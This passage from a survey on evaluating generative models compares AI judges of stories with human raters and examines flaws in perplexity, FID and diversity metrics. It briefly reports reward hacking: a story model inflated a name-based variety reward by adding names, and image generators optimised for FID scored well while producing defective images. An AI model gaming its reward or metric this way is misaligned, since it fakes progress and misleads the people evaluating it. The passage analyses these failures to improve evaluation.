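and even a perfect judge could reach a Pearson correlation of only about √0.49 = 0.7. For typical data that corresponds to a tau of about 0.5. Measured against such a limit, 0.31 for elaboration is respectable, but 0.01 for surprise is still a failure. In addition, 91% of the readers were native speakers of Italian and could choose an Italian version of each story, which a model had translated. The study also tested just one judge, which is older than the models that wrote the stories.

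These readers rated AI stories about as highly as human ones, whereas the experts in 2023 had ranked the human story first 89% of the time. Models had improved in between, but this time the human stories came from Reddit instead of *The New Yorker*, and most of the readers were not experts, so the two studies do not show how far AI has closed the gap.

### Where AI judges come close to people

Another study found an AI judge nearly as reliable as people. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, had people and Gemma 3, a small open model, label the same 100 stories. The model's labels matched the people's combined answer 89.9% of the time, while the people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time.

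Four of their seven questions were yes-or-no checks on whether the story follows the prompt, is complete, is coherent, and is free of remarks such as "Here is your story". Nearly all stories pass such checks, and the judge passed about 98% or more of the stories from the researchers' final models on each one. A judge that always said yes would therefore agree with people most of the time, and raw percentages, unlike kappa, do not correct for this chance agreement. The genre result is more convincing because the judge had to choose among nine labels. It matched people 82.7% of the time, while they matched one another 80.6% of the time.

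*Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (Habibzadeh, Khoshtab and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, because the same AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the same three people rated the same 80 children's stories for several qualities. Each story was meant to illustrate a proverb. Agreement was measured by intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly. On how well the stories illustrated their proverbs, the judge's agreement with the average human rating was 0.74, compared with 0.88 among the people. On creativity, the figures were 0.55 and 0.83.

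Habibzadeh and colleagues cite a different figure to justify using the judge. Counting it as a fourth rater lowered agreement on creativity from 0.83 among the three people to 0.79. But this measure describes the reliability of the raters' average, so it should rise with each rater added. A fourth person as consistent as the other three would have raised it to about 0.87.

*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge of four story qualities, such as whether the story is logical and complete. The judge's scores correlated at 0.44 with the median of three people's scores, while an average person's scores correlated at 0.40 with the median of the other two. This comparison slightly favours the judge, because a median of three ratings is less noisy than a median of two. In *Spoiler Alert* (2026), a study of tension in stories, an AI judge agreed with people less than they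 agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.257 against 0.395.

| Study | Quality rated | Measure | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solati Dehkordi and Lampos | Completeness | Raw agreement | 94.1% | 100% |
| Solati Dehkordi and Lampos | Genre | Raw agreement | 82.7% | 80.6% |
| Habibzadeh and colleagues | Match to the proverb | Intraclass correlation | 0.74 | 0.88 |
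| Habibzadeh and colleagues | Creativity | Intraclass correlation | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| *Retell, Reward, Repeat* | Four narrative qualities | Rank correlation | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| *Spoiler Alert* | Tension | Kappa | 0.257 | 0.395 |
| Tutone and colleagues | Surprise | Tau | 0.01 | – |

The measures differ between rows, so the figures can be compared only within a row. But the AI judges tend to do best on qualities that a reader can check against the text, such as genre or whether the story has an ending. Surprise is harder to check because it depends on what the reader expected, and therefore on what they have read before.

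Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, compared seven AI judges with five people on 200 very short Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence. On the human-written texts, the judges' average rank correlation with people was 0.40 for originality, 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. Originality in a single sentence depends largely on unusual wording, which a program can detect. Simple formulas for rare words and varied vocabulary agreed with people about as well as the best judge did. The judges may therefore struggle mainly with assessing how a text affects its reader.

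In that study, Modarres and colleagues gave judges rated examples, let three models vote and had models debate one another, but none of these more elaborate methods consistently improved agreement with people.

Because agreement varies so much depending on which quality is rated, a single overall score can hide where a judge fails. In their survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) recommend developing metrics for individual attributes of a narrative instead of one general benchmark of its quality.

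### Testing a judge for bias

An AI judge that compares two stories may favour the one it reads first. Researchers test for this position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge chooses story A over story B in 70 of 100 pairs when A comes first, and in 50 when A comes second. Averaged over the two orders, its preference for A is about 60%, and position adds or subtracts 10 points. Averaging removes the effect but requires twice as many comparisons. A judge that scores one story at a time cannot have this bias.

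Length is harder to deal with, because a longer story may really be better. Researchers can pad a story with sentences that add nothing and check whether its score rises. They can also control the length in advance. Chakrabarty and colleagues had the models expand each story until it was within 200 words of the magazine story, because evaluators are known to prefer longer texts. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tests two judges that run on local computers and separately checks for the effect of length.

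Another option is to calculate agreement separately for short and long stories. In *Spoiler Alert*, the judge agreed with the people's shared verdicts more on long stories (a kappa of 0.378) than on short ones (0.289). The people agreed with one another more on short stories (0.457) than on long ones (0.272). Because people could agree about the short stories, the judge's lower agreement on them shows a real weakness in the judge.

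AI judges may also prefer writing that resembles their own. The usual test hides who wrote each text, then compares the gap between the judge's ratings of human and AI texts with the gap in human readers' ratings. Tutone and colleagues ran this test, but none of their five writers was a Llama model, so the preference they found was for AI prose in general rather than for the judge's own. Another AI judge showed a similar preference when it ranked corrected machine translations above human ones. To find out whether a judge favours its own model, researchers need several judges that each rate every model's stories. If a model rates its own stories far above the rest and no other judge does, the likely cause is self-preference.

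A judge's score for one quality can also influence its scores for the others. Tutone and colleagues first had their judge give all 11 scores at once and found them too similar, so that a well-written but unoriginal story scored highly for both writing and originality. They then collected each score in a separate run. Modarres and colleagues found that their judges' scores also changed with the wording of the instructions, which researchers can check by repeating the test with several versions of the same question.

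### How nonsense gets a good score

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model gives four words in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Developers have long used perplexity to test language models on fixed human text, where a lower value means a better model.

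Generative perplexity reverses the roles. A new system writes the text, and an older model, usually GPT-2, predicts it. Researchers use this for diffusion language models, which refine all the words of a passage in parallel, because the ordinary perplexity of such models is very hard to calculate. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show that the reversed measure rewards the wrong thing. On average,

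ln(generative perplexity) × text length = variety of the system's texts + mismatch with the older model

Variety here means entropy, or how unpredictable the system's choice of text is. With fixed human text, the variety is the same for every model, so scores differ only because of the mismatch. A system that generates its own text can also lower its score by making its texts less varied. It gets the lowest, and therefore best, score by always producing the one text to which the older model assigns the highest probability.

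To show that this matters in practice, Franca and Tong built four text generators that need no training. One picks common words at random, and another does the same but repeats the first half of the text as the second half. A third repeats a list of the most common words. The fourth strings together common five-word phrases. The table compares the word-list generator with real web text and trained diffusion models. The last column is an Elo rating based on pairwise comparisons by the AI judge Nemotron.

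| Source of the text | Generative perplexity (lower is better) | Rating by AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages written by people | 17.1 | 2553 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 1691 |
| List of 400 common words, repeated | 19.6 | 679 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 2026 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 1505 |

The list, which begins with a comma, "the" and a full stop, scores better than Plaid, whose text reads like normal English. On another collection, a list of 64 words scored 29.4, while real sentences scored 56.9 and the best trained model 72.1. Repetition improves the list's score because after the first round the older model can predict what comes next.

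Researchers usually report a second number, the variety of words within each text, to catch repetitive text. The 400-word list also passes this check, scoring 5.93, higher than the 5.48 of real web pages, because it contains so many different words. The check cannot detect that the generator produces exactly the same text every time.

AI judges were much better at detecting nonsense. Franca and Tong tried four, and three of them ranked all four nonsense generators below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, often called both texts poor and declared a tie. Nine people also compared the trained models' texts, and their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.67 with that of the AI judge Nemotron. The people saw only the first 35 words of each text and rated two of the models above real web pages, so their judgments are weak evidence about longer passages.

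### Ten stories from one prompt

Even a good judge of single texts can overlook that a system's texts are all alike. Nemotron ranked CoBit-M third among the 12 trained models, although CoBit-M's texts overlapped heavily with one another. CoBit-M came last on metrics that compare whole collections of generated and human text. The general reason, according to Franca and Tong, is that a system's average score can never exceed the score of its best text, and the system reaches that maximum by producing its best text every time. This holds for human ratings as well as for AI judges and perplexity.

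Some of the experts who judged stories with the Torrance test noticed that the AI stories reused the same wording, because they read several in a row. One found "inky sky" and "etched" in story after story, and another kept seeing "tendrils" and "inky darkness". None of the 14 tests measures repetition between stories. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos cite earlier research in which help from AI made individual writers' texts seem more creative but made the group's texts more alike.

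Researchers measure how alike a system's stories are by having it write several for one prompt and scoring the set. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used sets of ten. Their AI judge labelled each story with one of nine genres, three tones and three styles, and they counted how many different labels appeared in each set. They also counted how often names recurred and measured the distance between the stories' embeddings. Ten stories from Llama 3.1, a small open model, covered about two of the nine genres on average. After the model was trained with a reward for variety, they covered more than three.

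An early version of the reward scored each story by the share of its names that also appeared in the other stories, and the model exploited this by adding names, from 28 different ones per set to 62. After Solati Dehkordi and Lampos capped the number of names that counted, the model used 26 different names per set and repeated fewer of them than before training.

They also had three people read five stories per prompt and give each set a score from 1 to 5 for quality and another for diversity. The table compares the new method, DivLM, with two other training methods.

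| Method | Quality (people) | Diversity (people) | Diversity (labels and names, 0–1) | Embedding distance (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 | 0.38 | 0.135 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.64 | 0.236 |
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.71 | 0.226 |

DDPO's stories had the largest embedding distance, but people found them little more diverse than DQO's. Fewer than 2% of the DDPO stories were complete, and Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people don't give much credit for variety among bad stories. The score from labels and names ranked the three methods in the same order as people did, but put DDPO much closer to DivLM than people did. Human stories for the test prompts had an embedding distance of 0.297, so even the improved model's stories varied less than human ones.

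Labels can also miss a shared plot. Ten stories could cover all nine genres and still each have a lonely hero who finds a mysterious letter. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares the stories themselves by asking people and an AI judge which of two stories is closer to a third. The judge also rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It agreed with people on 92.8% of the 69 sets of three stories where it chose 5, but no more often than chance where it chose 2 or 3. Researchers could therefore use the judge for cases where it is confident and ask people about the rest.

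## Images: the Fréchet distance and human judgements of realism

Human judgements of images are quick to collect, because a viewer can often tell in less than half a second that a picture is not a photograph, whereas judging a story takes several minutes. Most papers on image generators nevertheless rank them with an automatic metric, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. FID compares a whole collection of generated images with a collection of real ones.

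### How FID works

1. Generate a large number of images, usually 50,000, and choose a set of real ones, usually the photographs that the generator learned from.
2. Pass every image through Inception-v3, an encoder that learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Keep the 2,048 numbers with which the network describes the image just before it picks a category.
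3. For each collection, calculate the mean of these numbers and their covariance, a table of how much each number varies and how each pair varies together.
4. Apply the formula

FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

Here μr and Σr are the mean and covariance of the real images, μg and Σg are those of the generated images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the average generated image differs from the average real one, and the second grows when the two collections vary by different amounts or in different ways. A lower FID is better.

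If the encoder gave only one number per image, the formula would reduce to

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose the real images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. System A has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3, so its distance is 2² + 0² = 4. System B has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so its distance is 0² + 2² = 4. The score is therefore the same for A, whose images are varied but slightly off, and B, whose images are typical but too alike.

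Real photographs don't score zero either. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 between ImageNet's training photographs and 50,000 ImageNet photographs that generators do not train on. Researchers also use the same formula with encoders for music or movement.

### Real or fake?

The most direct way to measure realism is to ask people to tell generated images from real ones. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) adapted a method from psychophysics, the study of perception. An image appears, at first for half a second, followed by four noise patterns that stop the viewer from processing it further, and the viewer answers "real" or "fake". Correct answers shorten the display time for later images and wrong answers lengthen it, within a range of 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. The display time settles near the point where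 the viewer gives about 75% correct answers. On small pictures of celebrities' faces, viewers needed 439 milliseconds to tell StyleGAN's images from real ones and 364 milliseconds for ProGAN's. Two other generators scored at or near 100 milliseconds, the shortest time the test allowed.

A cheaper version has no time limit. Each viewer labels 50 real and 50 generated images, and the score is the share of wrong answers, or human error rate. A score of 50% means people cannot tell the two apart, and a higher score means the generated images look more real to them than the photographs do. This version takes ten minutes per viewer instead of an hour, costs $60 for 30 viewers, and ranked the face generators in the same order.

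StyleGAN's images had an error rate of 50.7% and ProGAN's 40.3%, but FID ranked them in the opposite order, with scores of 131.7 for StyleGAN and 2.5 for ProGAN. This may be partly because Zhou and colleagues used truncation, a StyleGAN setting that avoids unusual images. On a second collection of faces, truncation raised the error rate from 19.0% to 27.6%. It also makes the generated images less varied, which can worsen FID but which people can't see when they judge one image at a time.

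### The 2023 comparison of 41 generators

The largest study of this kind, *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023), compared 17 metrics with human judgements of 41 generators. The generators were trained on four datasets, namely ImageNet, faces (FFHQ), bedrooms (LSUN) and CIFAR10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. At least 25 people tested each generator. They practised on 40 images, then labelled 200, half of them real, and learned the right answer after each one. The study collected more than 207,000 answers from 1,036 people.

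Each person saw images from only one generator, so adding a strong generator to the study could not lower the others' scores the way it does in listening tests. But the generated images did affect how people judged the real photographs. People called 14.5% of photographs from a pool of 2,000 ImageNet images fake when the generated images came from StyleGAN-XL, and 32.9% of photographs from the same pool fake when they came from the most realistic generator.

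The table shows the ImageNet results in order of FID. GANs are trained against a second network that learns to detect their images. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step.

| Generator | Type | FID (lower is better) | Human error rate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL-2 | Diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 21.2% |
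| LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| ADMG-ADMU | Diffusion | 4.75 | 26.9% |
| ADMG | Diffusion | 5.58 | 24.8% |
| Mask-GIT | Transformer | 5.63 | 18.3% |
| BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 | 15.8% |
| RQ-Transformer | Transformer | 9.71 | 22.3% |
| ADM | Diffusion | 11.84 | 26.6% |
| DiT-XL-2, strong guidance | Diffusion | 17.24 | 33.0% |

Kendall's tau between the FID ranking and the human ranking is −0.09, so FID was no use for predicting which generator people would find more realistic. StyleGAN-XL had the second-best FID but fooled people least often. People found diffusion models the most realistic on ImageNet, bedrooms and CIFAR10, and about as realistic as GANs on faces. A researcher who relied on FID in 2023 would have underrated diffusion models.

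FID also measures diversity, so a generator that makes realistic but repetitive images should get a poor score. That explains the last row, because strong guidance pushes each image towards what is typical of its category and makes the images very alike. Diversity doesn't explain the rest of the table. GigaGAN's images varied less within each category than those of most diffusion models, but GigaGAN still had a better FID than most of them. Stein and colleagues also checked whether people mistook unusual photographs for fakes, and found almost no sign of it.

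Neither the human test nor FID can detect copying, because a generator that reproduced its training photographs would fool people half the time and have an almost perfect FID. Stein and colleagues searched for near-identical copies and found them in the output of most generators trained on CIFAR10, but found no conclusive evidence of exact copies for the other three datasets.

### An encoder trained to name objects

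Stein and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to Inception. They added one image at a time to a large set and mapped which parts of each image most influenced the distance. For faces, the important parts were usually outside the face. For bedrooms, Inception responded mainly to one object. In both cases the highlighted area matched the ImageNet category the network would have assigned, which makes sense for a network trained only to name objects. A newer network trained to classify more images into more categories had the same problem.

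DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images without category labels to give similar numerical descriptions to different views of the same image. Its maps covered the main objects and the structure of the whole scene, and Stein and colleagues recommended it as a replacement for Inception.

In *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) calculated how well many metrics agree with the human error rates from 2023. A perfect metric would score −1, because the error rate should rise as the distance falls.

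| Metric | Encoder | CIFAR10 | ImageNet | Bedrooms | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | Inception (FID) | −0.96 | 0.37 | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| Fréchet distance | SimCLRv2 | −0.37 | 0.52 | −0.54 | 0.19 |
| Fréchet distance | DINOv2 | −0.98 | −0.76 | −0.93 | −0.50 |
| Kernel distance | Inception | −0.95 | 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.60 |
| Kernel distance | DINOv2 | −0.96 | −0.78 | −0.92 | −0.47 |
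| Kernel distance (CMMD) | CLIP | −0.96 | −0.67 | −0.98 | −0.20 |
| SAS | None | −0.77 | −0.69 | −0.96 | −0.90 |

A kernel distance adds the average similarity between pairs of real images to the average similarity between pairs of generated images, then subtracts twice the average similarity between real and generated images. The result is about zero if the two collections are alike. In the table, changing the encoder makes a large difference, but changing the distance while keeping the same encoder makes almost none. Learning without labels is not enough to make an encoder better than Inception, since SimCLRv2 also learned that way and, with the Fréchet distance, does worse than Inception on three of the four collections.

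DINOv2 is weakest on faces. With only nine face generators, a correlation weaker than about 0.67 could easily be due to chance, so the table doesn't show which of the two encoders is better for faces.

SAS, which Ristori and colleagues designed, needs no general-purpose encoder. For each generator, they train a new classifier to tell its images from real ones. They then combine the classifier's accuracy a, a number from 0 to 1, with s, a measure of how strongly individual pixels affect its decisions:

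SAS = a + a^100 × (1 − s)

Such classifiers are often nearly perfect, even on images that fool people, so accuracy alone separates the generators poorly. The second part of the formula matters only when accuracy is nearly perfect, because 0.99^100 is 0.37 but 0.95^100 is 0.006. SAS was the only metric in their comparison with a statistically significant correlation on all four collections, although DINOv2 did better on CIFAR10 and ImageNet. The scaling of s differs between CIFAR10 and the other collections, and all the generators date from 2023 or earlier, so a test on new generators would be more convincing.

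### Matching the mean and covariance

Two collections of images can have the same mean and covariance and still be very different. Suppose an encoder gives each image a single number, its brightness, and that for real images this number follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator that makes only dark images (−1) and bright ones (+1), in equal numbers, has the same mean and standard deviation, so its Fréchet distance from the real images is zero.

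Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, showed in August that noise can get a better FID than real photographs. Chen started with 512 images of random noise and used a program to adjust their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The adjusted images still look like noise to a person, but their FID was 24.7, while a second set of 512 real photographs had an FID of 58.6 (lower is better).

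The test somewhat favoured the noise images, because the program fitted them directly to the first sample of real images, while a second sample of real images differs from the first by chance. But a metric that measured realism would never have rated the noise above the photographs.

This weakness probably had little to do with the disagreement in 2023. The kernel distance in Stein and colleagues' study also responds to differences that the mean and covariance miss, such as skewness, and it ranked the generators almost exactly as the Fréchet distance did. Ordinary generators are not trained to match only the mean and covariance, but the weakness matters when developers optimise a generator for FID.

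Chen proposes a replacement called ZID, which combines six measures of similarity within the two collections. To test whether a score is higher than chance would produce, the program repeatedly mixes the two collections, splits them at random and recalculates the score. The noise images scored 17.2 and the real ones 0.86, and none of 499 random splits scored as high as the noise images. ZID can also indicate whether a generator's images vary too little or too much. It tests whether two collections differ, but does not measure how real the images look to people.

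### Too few images

FID calculated from a limited number of images is too high on average. Two samples of n images from the same source have slightly different means, and the expected squared difference for one encoder feature is 2σ²/n, where σ² is the feature's variance. Squared differences are never negative, so they add up over the 2,048 features instead of cancelling out. Sampling error in the covariance also raises FID. When Chen compared two separate sets of real CIFAR10 images, FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000.

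A perfect generator can have an FID of 24 if the sample is small, so scores based on different numbers of images are not comparable. Researchers can calculate FID for several sample sizes and extrapolate to an infinite one, but Stein and colleagues found that this only reduces the bias. DINOv2 needed only 20,000 images to be as accurate as Inception with 50,000. If every generator in a comparison has the same number of images, the bias should be similar for all of them and rarely change the ranking.

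Small differences in how images are prepared also affect FID. Stein and colleagues found that the method used to shrink the face photographs changed the FID of one generator, StyleGAN2-ada, by 1.0, while the two best face generators in their study were only 0.15 apart.

### Defects in a small part of the image

People immediately notice a hand with six fingers, but the extra finger may hardly change an encoder's description of the image. Inception divides an image into an 8 × 8 grid, describes each square with a set of numbers, and averages the 64 sets, so a change in one square's numbers is divided by 64 in the final description.

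Jia, Luo and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) that this averaging hides local defects, and that the encoder's training makes the problem worse. An encoder that learns to recognise a dog regardless of blur, lighting or texture learns to ignore the details people use to judge quality. Switching to CLIP or DINOv2 does not fully solve this, because these networks also reduce an image to one list of numbers.

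Jia and colleagues instead use a program that turns each image into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096, which hold enough detail to reconstruct the picture. Their metric compares how often each code, and each pair of neighbouring codes, appears in real and generated images. When they damaged 1,000 images in ten steps, for example by adding noise or shuffling blocks, the metric rose at every step. This shows that the codes capture the damage, but not how much of FID's disagreement with people comes from averaging. DINOv2's strong results on ImageNet and bedrooms suggest that averaging was not the main cause of that disagreement in 2023. It may matter more for recent generators, whose remaining faults are often small.

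To test metrics on more than photographs, Jia and colleagues also built a collection of 210,000 generated images in 62 visual forms, such as watercolours, diagrams and medical images. At least three experts rated each image on 14 aspects, including composition, lighting and the severity of visible defects.

### The choice of real images

FID also depends on which real images researchers use for comparison. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate images for six collections of real images, with 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally gave better images. FID improved with more steps on two collections of faces, but got worse on ImageNet and on COCO and Flickr30K, two collections of varied everyday photographs.

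The difference depends on how varied the real images are. Images in a collection of faces are fairly similar, so a generator lowers its FID mainly by making each image look right. In a varied collection, FID depends more on whether the generated images cover the whole range. Lee and Pak measured the two separately, using precision, the share of generated images that lie close to a real one, and recall, the share of real images that lie close to a generated one. For the faces in FFHQ, precision accounted for 99% of the variation in FID and recall for 67%. For COCO, precision accounted for 68% and recall for 83%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because precision and recall change together.

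FID responded to extra steps differently across collections, and how tightly the real images cluster explained about 71% of those differences. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, or the Fréchet distance with a kernel distance, did not remove the effect. But six collections are few for such an analysis, and Lee and Pak measured quality with ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, rather than with new human ratings.

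They recommend using a concentrated collection such as faces, or reporting how spread out the real images are. Using faces may not be enough, because in Ristori and colleagues' table the Fréchet distance correlates only moderately with human judgements of faces, with either Inception or DINOv2.

### Training a generator to lower FID

For years, developers improved FID indirectly, by keeping the designs and settings that gave better scores. Yang and colleagues found a way to train a generator directly on the distance. A reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, but a training step can handle only about 1,000. They therefore keep a running estimate of the mean and covariance over recent images, and adjust the generator at each step using only the newest batch.

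They applied the method to an existing ImageNet generator with different encoders. The table also shows FDr⁶, their alternative to FID. For each of six encoders, they divide the generated images' distance from the training photographs by the distance of real photographs that were not used for training:

FDr = distance(generated, training) / distance(unseen real, training)

FDr⁶ is the average of the six ratios. Unseen real photographs score 1, and a score of 2 means that the generated images are, on average, twice as far from the training photographs as the unseen real ones are.

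| Encoders used in training | FID | Ratio with CLIP | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| *Unseen real photographs* | *1.68* | *1.00* | *1.00* |

The generator trained on Inception got a much better FID than real photographs do, but its images were not the best. The generators trained on SigLIP or DINOv2 produced objects with better structure, although their FID was worse than before training. The CLIP column is the fairest comparison because Yang and colleagues did not use CLIP to train any of these versions, so none could have learned to exploit it.

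In a stress test, the generator was trained much more aggressively on Inception-based scores. It reached an FID of 2.09, better than DiT-XL-2's in the 2023 study, but its images had unnatural colours and obvious defects. Its FDr⁶ rose to 50.66.

Yang and colleagues then collected 2,929 votes from 17 people comparing images. Each voter saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet category and chose the more realistic grid or called a tie. Voters preferred the trained generators to the original ones. They also preferred real photographs to every generator, including the best one, which had an FID of 0.77 against 1.68 for the photographs. The votes agree with FDr⁶, which gave that generator 1.89. The panel was small, however, and one bad image can decide a vote between two grids.

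A generator may still exploit faults that several encoders share. *AdvFD* (August 2026) calls this "Fréchet hacking" and adds an encoder that keeps learning during training, so that it can detect differences the fixed encoders miss.

*FeaTok* (Zhang, Lavoie and colleagues, October 2026) uses FDr⁶ as its main metric because FID can put recent generators in the wrong order. Measured with Inception, images from RAR-XXL, one of the older generators tested, were closer to the training photographs than unseen real photographs were, with a ratio of 0.88, but with CLIP the ratio was 40.48. Because FDr⁶ is an average, it depends heavily on the encoders with the largest ratios, and CLIP alone accounts for 45% of RAR-XXL's total. Yang and colleagues themselves describe FDr⁶ as more robust than FID but no replacement for human evaluation.

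### Closeness to an original and realism

When a program sharpens a blurred photograph, researchers can compare the result with the original as well as judge its realism. Blau and Michaeli proved in 2018 that these two goals conflict. Let X be the original, X̂ the restored image, Δ an error measure such as squared difference, and d a distance between the distributions of original and restored images. The best realism possible for an average error of at most D is

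P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to average Δ(X, X̂) ≤ D

They showed that, for any error measure, P(D) can only fall or stay the same as D grows. Once a program has reached this limit, it cannot make its images more realistic without also moving them further from the originals on average.

Suppose blur has made it impossible to tell whether a pixel was black (0) or white (1), and both are equally likely. A program can choose among these outputs:

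| Output | Average squared error | Fréchet distance from real pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 at random | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 at random | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 0 or 1 at random | 0.50 | 0 |

The grey pixel has the lowest error, but no real image contains it. Programs that minimise squared error make whole photographs look soft and smeared for the same reason. The gesture system that holds both hands at half height does the same thing. Choosing black or white at random looks right but doubles the error. When error is measured as a squared difference, perfect realism never requires more than double the minimum error. The second row is a worthwhile trade-off, since 4% more error reduces the distance by 36%.

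The theorem relates directly to the real-or-fake test, because a viewer who knew both distributions perfectly would have an error rate of (1 − d)/2. Here d is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Real viewers make more mistakes, so an error rate near 50% does not prove that the two distributions are the same.

### Judging how varied the images are

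The human tests in this section asked about realism or the quality of individual images, not about diversity. Yang and colleagues' voters saw nine images at once, but chose the more realistic grid. The same layout could test diversity if voters saw two grids of images from the same category and chose the more varied one.

Raters looking at a grid of nine images can notice that every dog faces left, but they are less likely to notice what is missing. Suppose one generator can draw 20 breeds of dog and another only ten, each breed equally often. Nine images from the first show 7.4 different breeds on average, and nine from the second show 6.1. One grid would rarely show which generator is more varied, so researchers would need many grids or larger ones. Raters should also judge quality separately from variety, as they did for sets of stories.

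People can also look for duplicates, a method that Arora and Zhang proposed in 2017. A program picks the most similar pairs from a batch of generated images, and a person decides whether any pair shows essentially the same picture. By the birthday problem, if half of all batches of s images contain a duplicate, the generator is producing about s²/1.39 different images, assuming that all are equally likely. For batches of 400, that is roughly 115,000. Recognising a duplicate is easier than rating variety, but the test doesn't measure how much the images differ from one another.

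The Vendi score automates the counting. It measures the similarity of every pair of images in a set and converts the result into an effective number of different images. Ten identical images score 1, ten completely different ones score 10, and two completely different images, each included twice, score 2. Stein and colleagues calculated it for 100 images from each ImageNet category and for 50,000 images from all categories together. The table compares the training photographs with images from the generator DiT-XL-2 at its normal setting and with strong guidance, which makes the images visibly more alike.

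| Images compared | Encoder | Photographs | DiT-XL-2 | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each category | Inception | 6.04 | 5.50 | 3.25 |
| Within each category | DINOv2 | 15.93 | 14.17 | 5.61 |
| Within each category | MAE | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| All categories together | Inception | 88.57 | 89.03 | 129.92 |
| All categories together | DINOv2 | 762.52 | 688.53 | 671.54 |

Within categories, every encoder gave the guided images a lower score than the normal ones. Across all categories, Inception gave the guided images the highest score of the three, probably because guidance makes the categories more distinct. A diversity score for the whole collection can therefore rise while the images in each category become more alike. The size of the score also depends on the encoder, and with MAE, 100 different photographs count as barely more than one.

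Recall is another common measure of diversity, but when computed with DINOv2, it correlated at 0.98 with human error rates on bedrooms. Stein and colleagues take such correlations as evidence that recall measures realism as well as diversity. But the generators that made the most realistic bedrooms may also have made the most varied ones, and the two explanations are hard to separate without human ratings of diversity.

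Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *RA-ClipScore* that common diversity metrics respond to colour, texture and category but do not explicitly measure where objects appear. If generated medical scans always put the tumour in the centre, a program trained on them may fail to find tumours elsewhere. Their metric reveals this repetition by comparing how often an attribute appears in each part of the image in real and generated collections.

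## Images and video from text: rating fit to the prompt

FID doesn't take the prompts into account, so a generator can have a good FID and still draw the wrong things. To measure fit, someone has to check each image against its own prompt. This is simpler than judging whether a gesture fits a sentence, because a prompt such as "a wooden giraffe to the left of a red car" names things that a rater can look for. For gestures, researchers compare ratings of the gesture with its own speech and with other speech.

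### Overall scores, checklists and marked words

Researchers can ask about the giraffe in several ways:

| Format | Sample question | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | "How well does the image match the prompt, from 1 to 5?" | How close the image is, but not what is wrong |
| Checklist | "Is there a giraffe? Is it wooden? Is it to the left of the car?" | Which object, count or relation is wrong |
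| Marked words | "Mark every word that the image gets wrong." | Which part of the prompt failed, without a list of questions |
| Aspect scores | "Does the image match the prompt? Is it well drawn?" | Whether an attractive image matches poorly |
| Pairwise comparison | "Which image matches the prompt better?" | Which of two images is closer |

For *Rectify Then Diffuse* (2026), a method that helps generators keep the objects in a prompt apart, 11 people gave each image a single score from 0 to 5. Such scores are quick to collect, but an image missing an object and an image with an object on the wrong side could both get a 3.

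In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people rate the same images from four generators using four rating formats. The table shows agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha), averaged over the generators.

| Format | Prompts from existing collections | Prompts written to test particular skills |
|---|---|---|
| Marked words | 0.76 | 0.69 |
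| Checklist | 0.66 | 0.73 |
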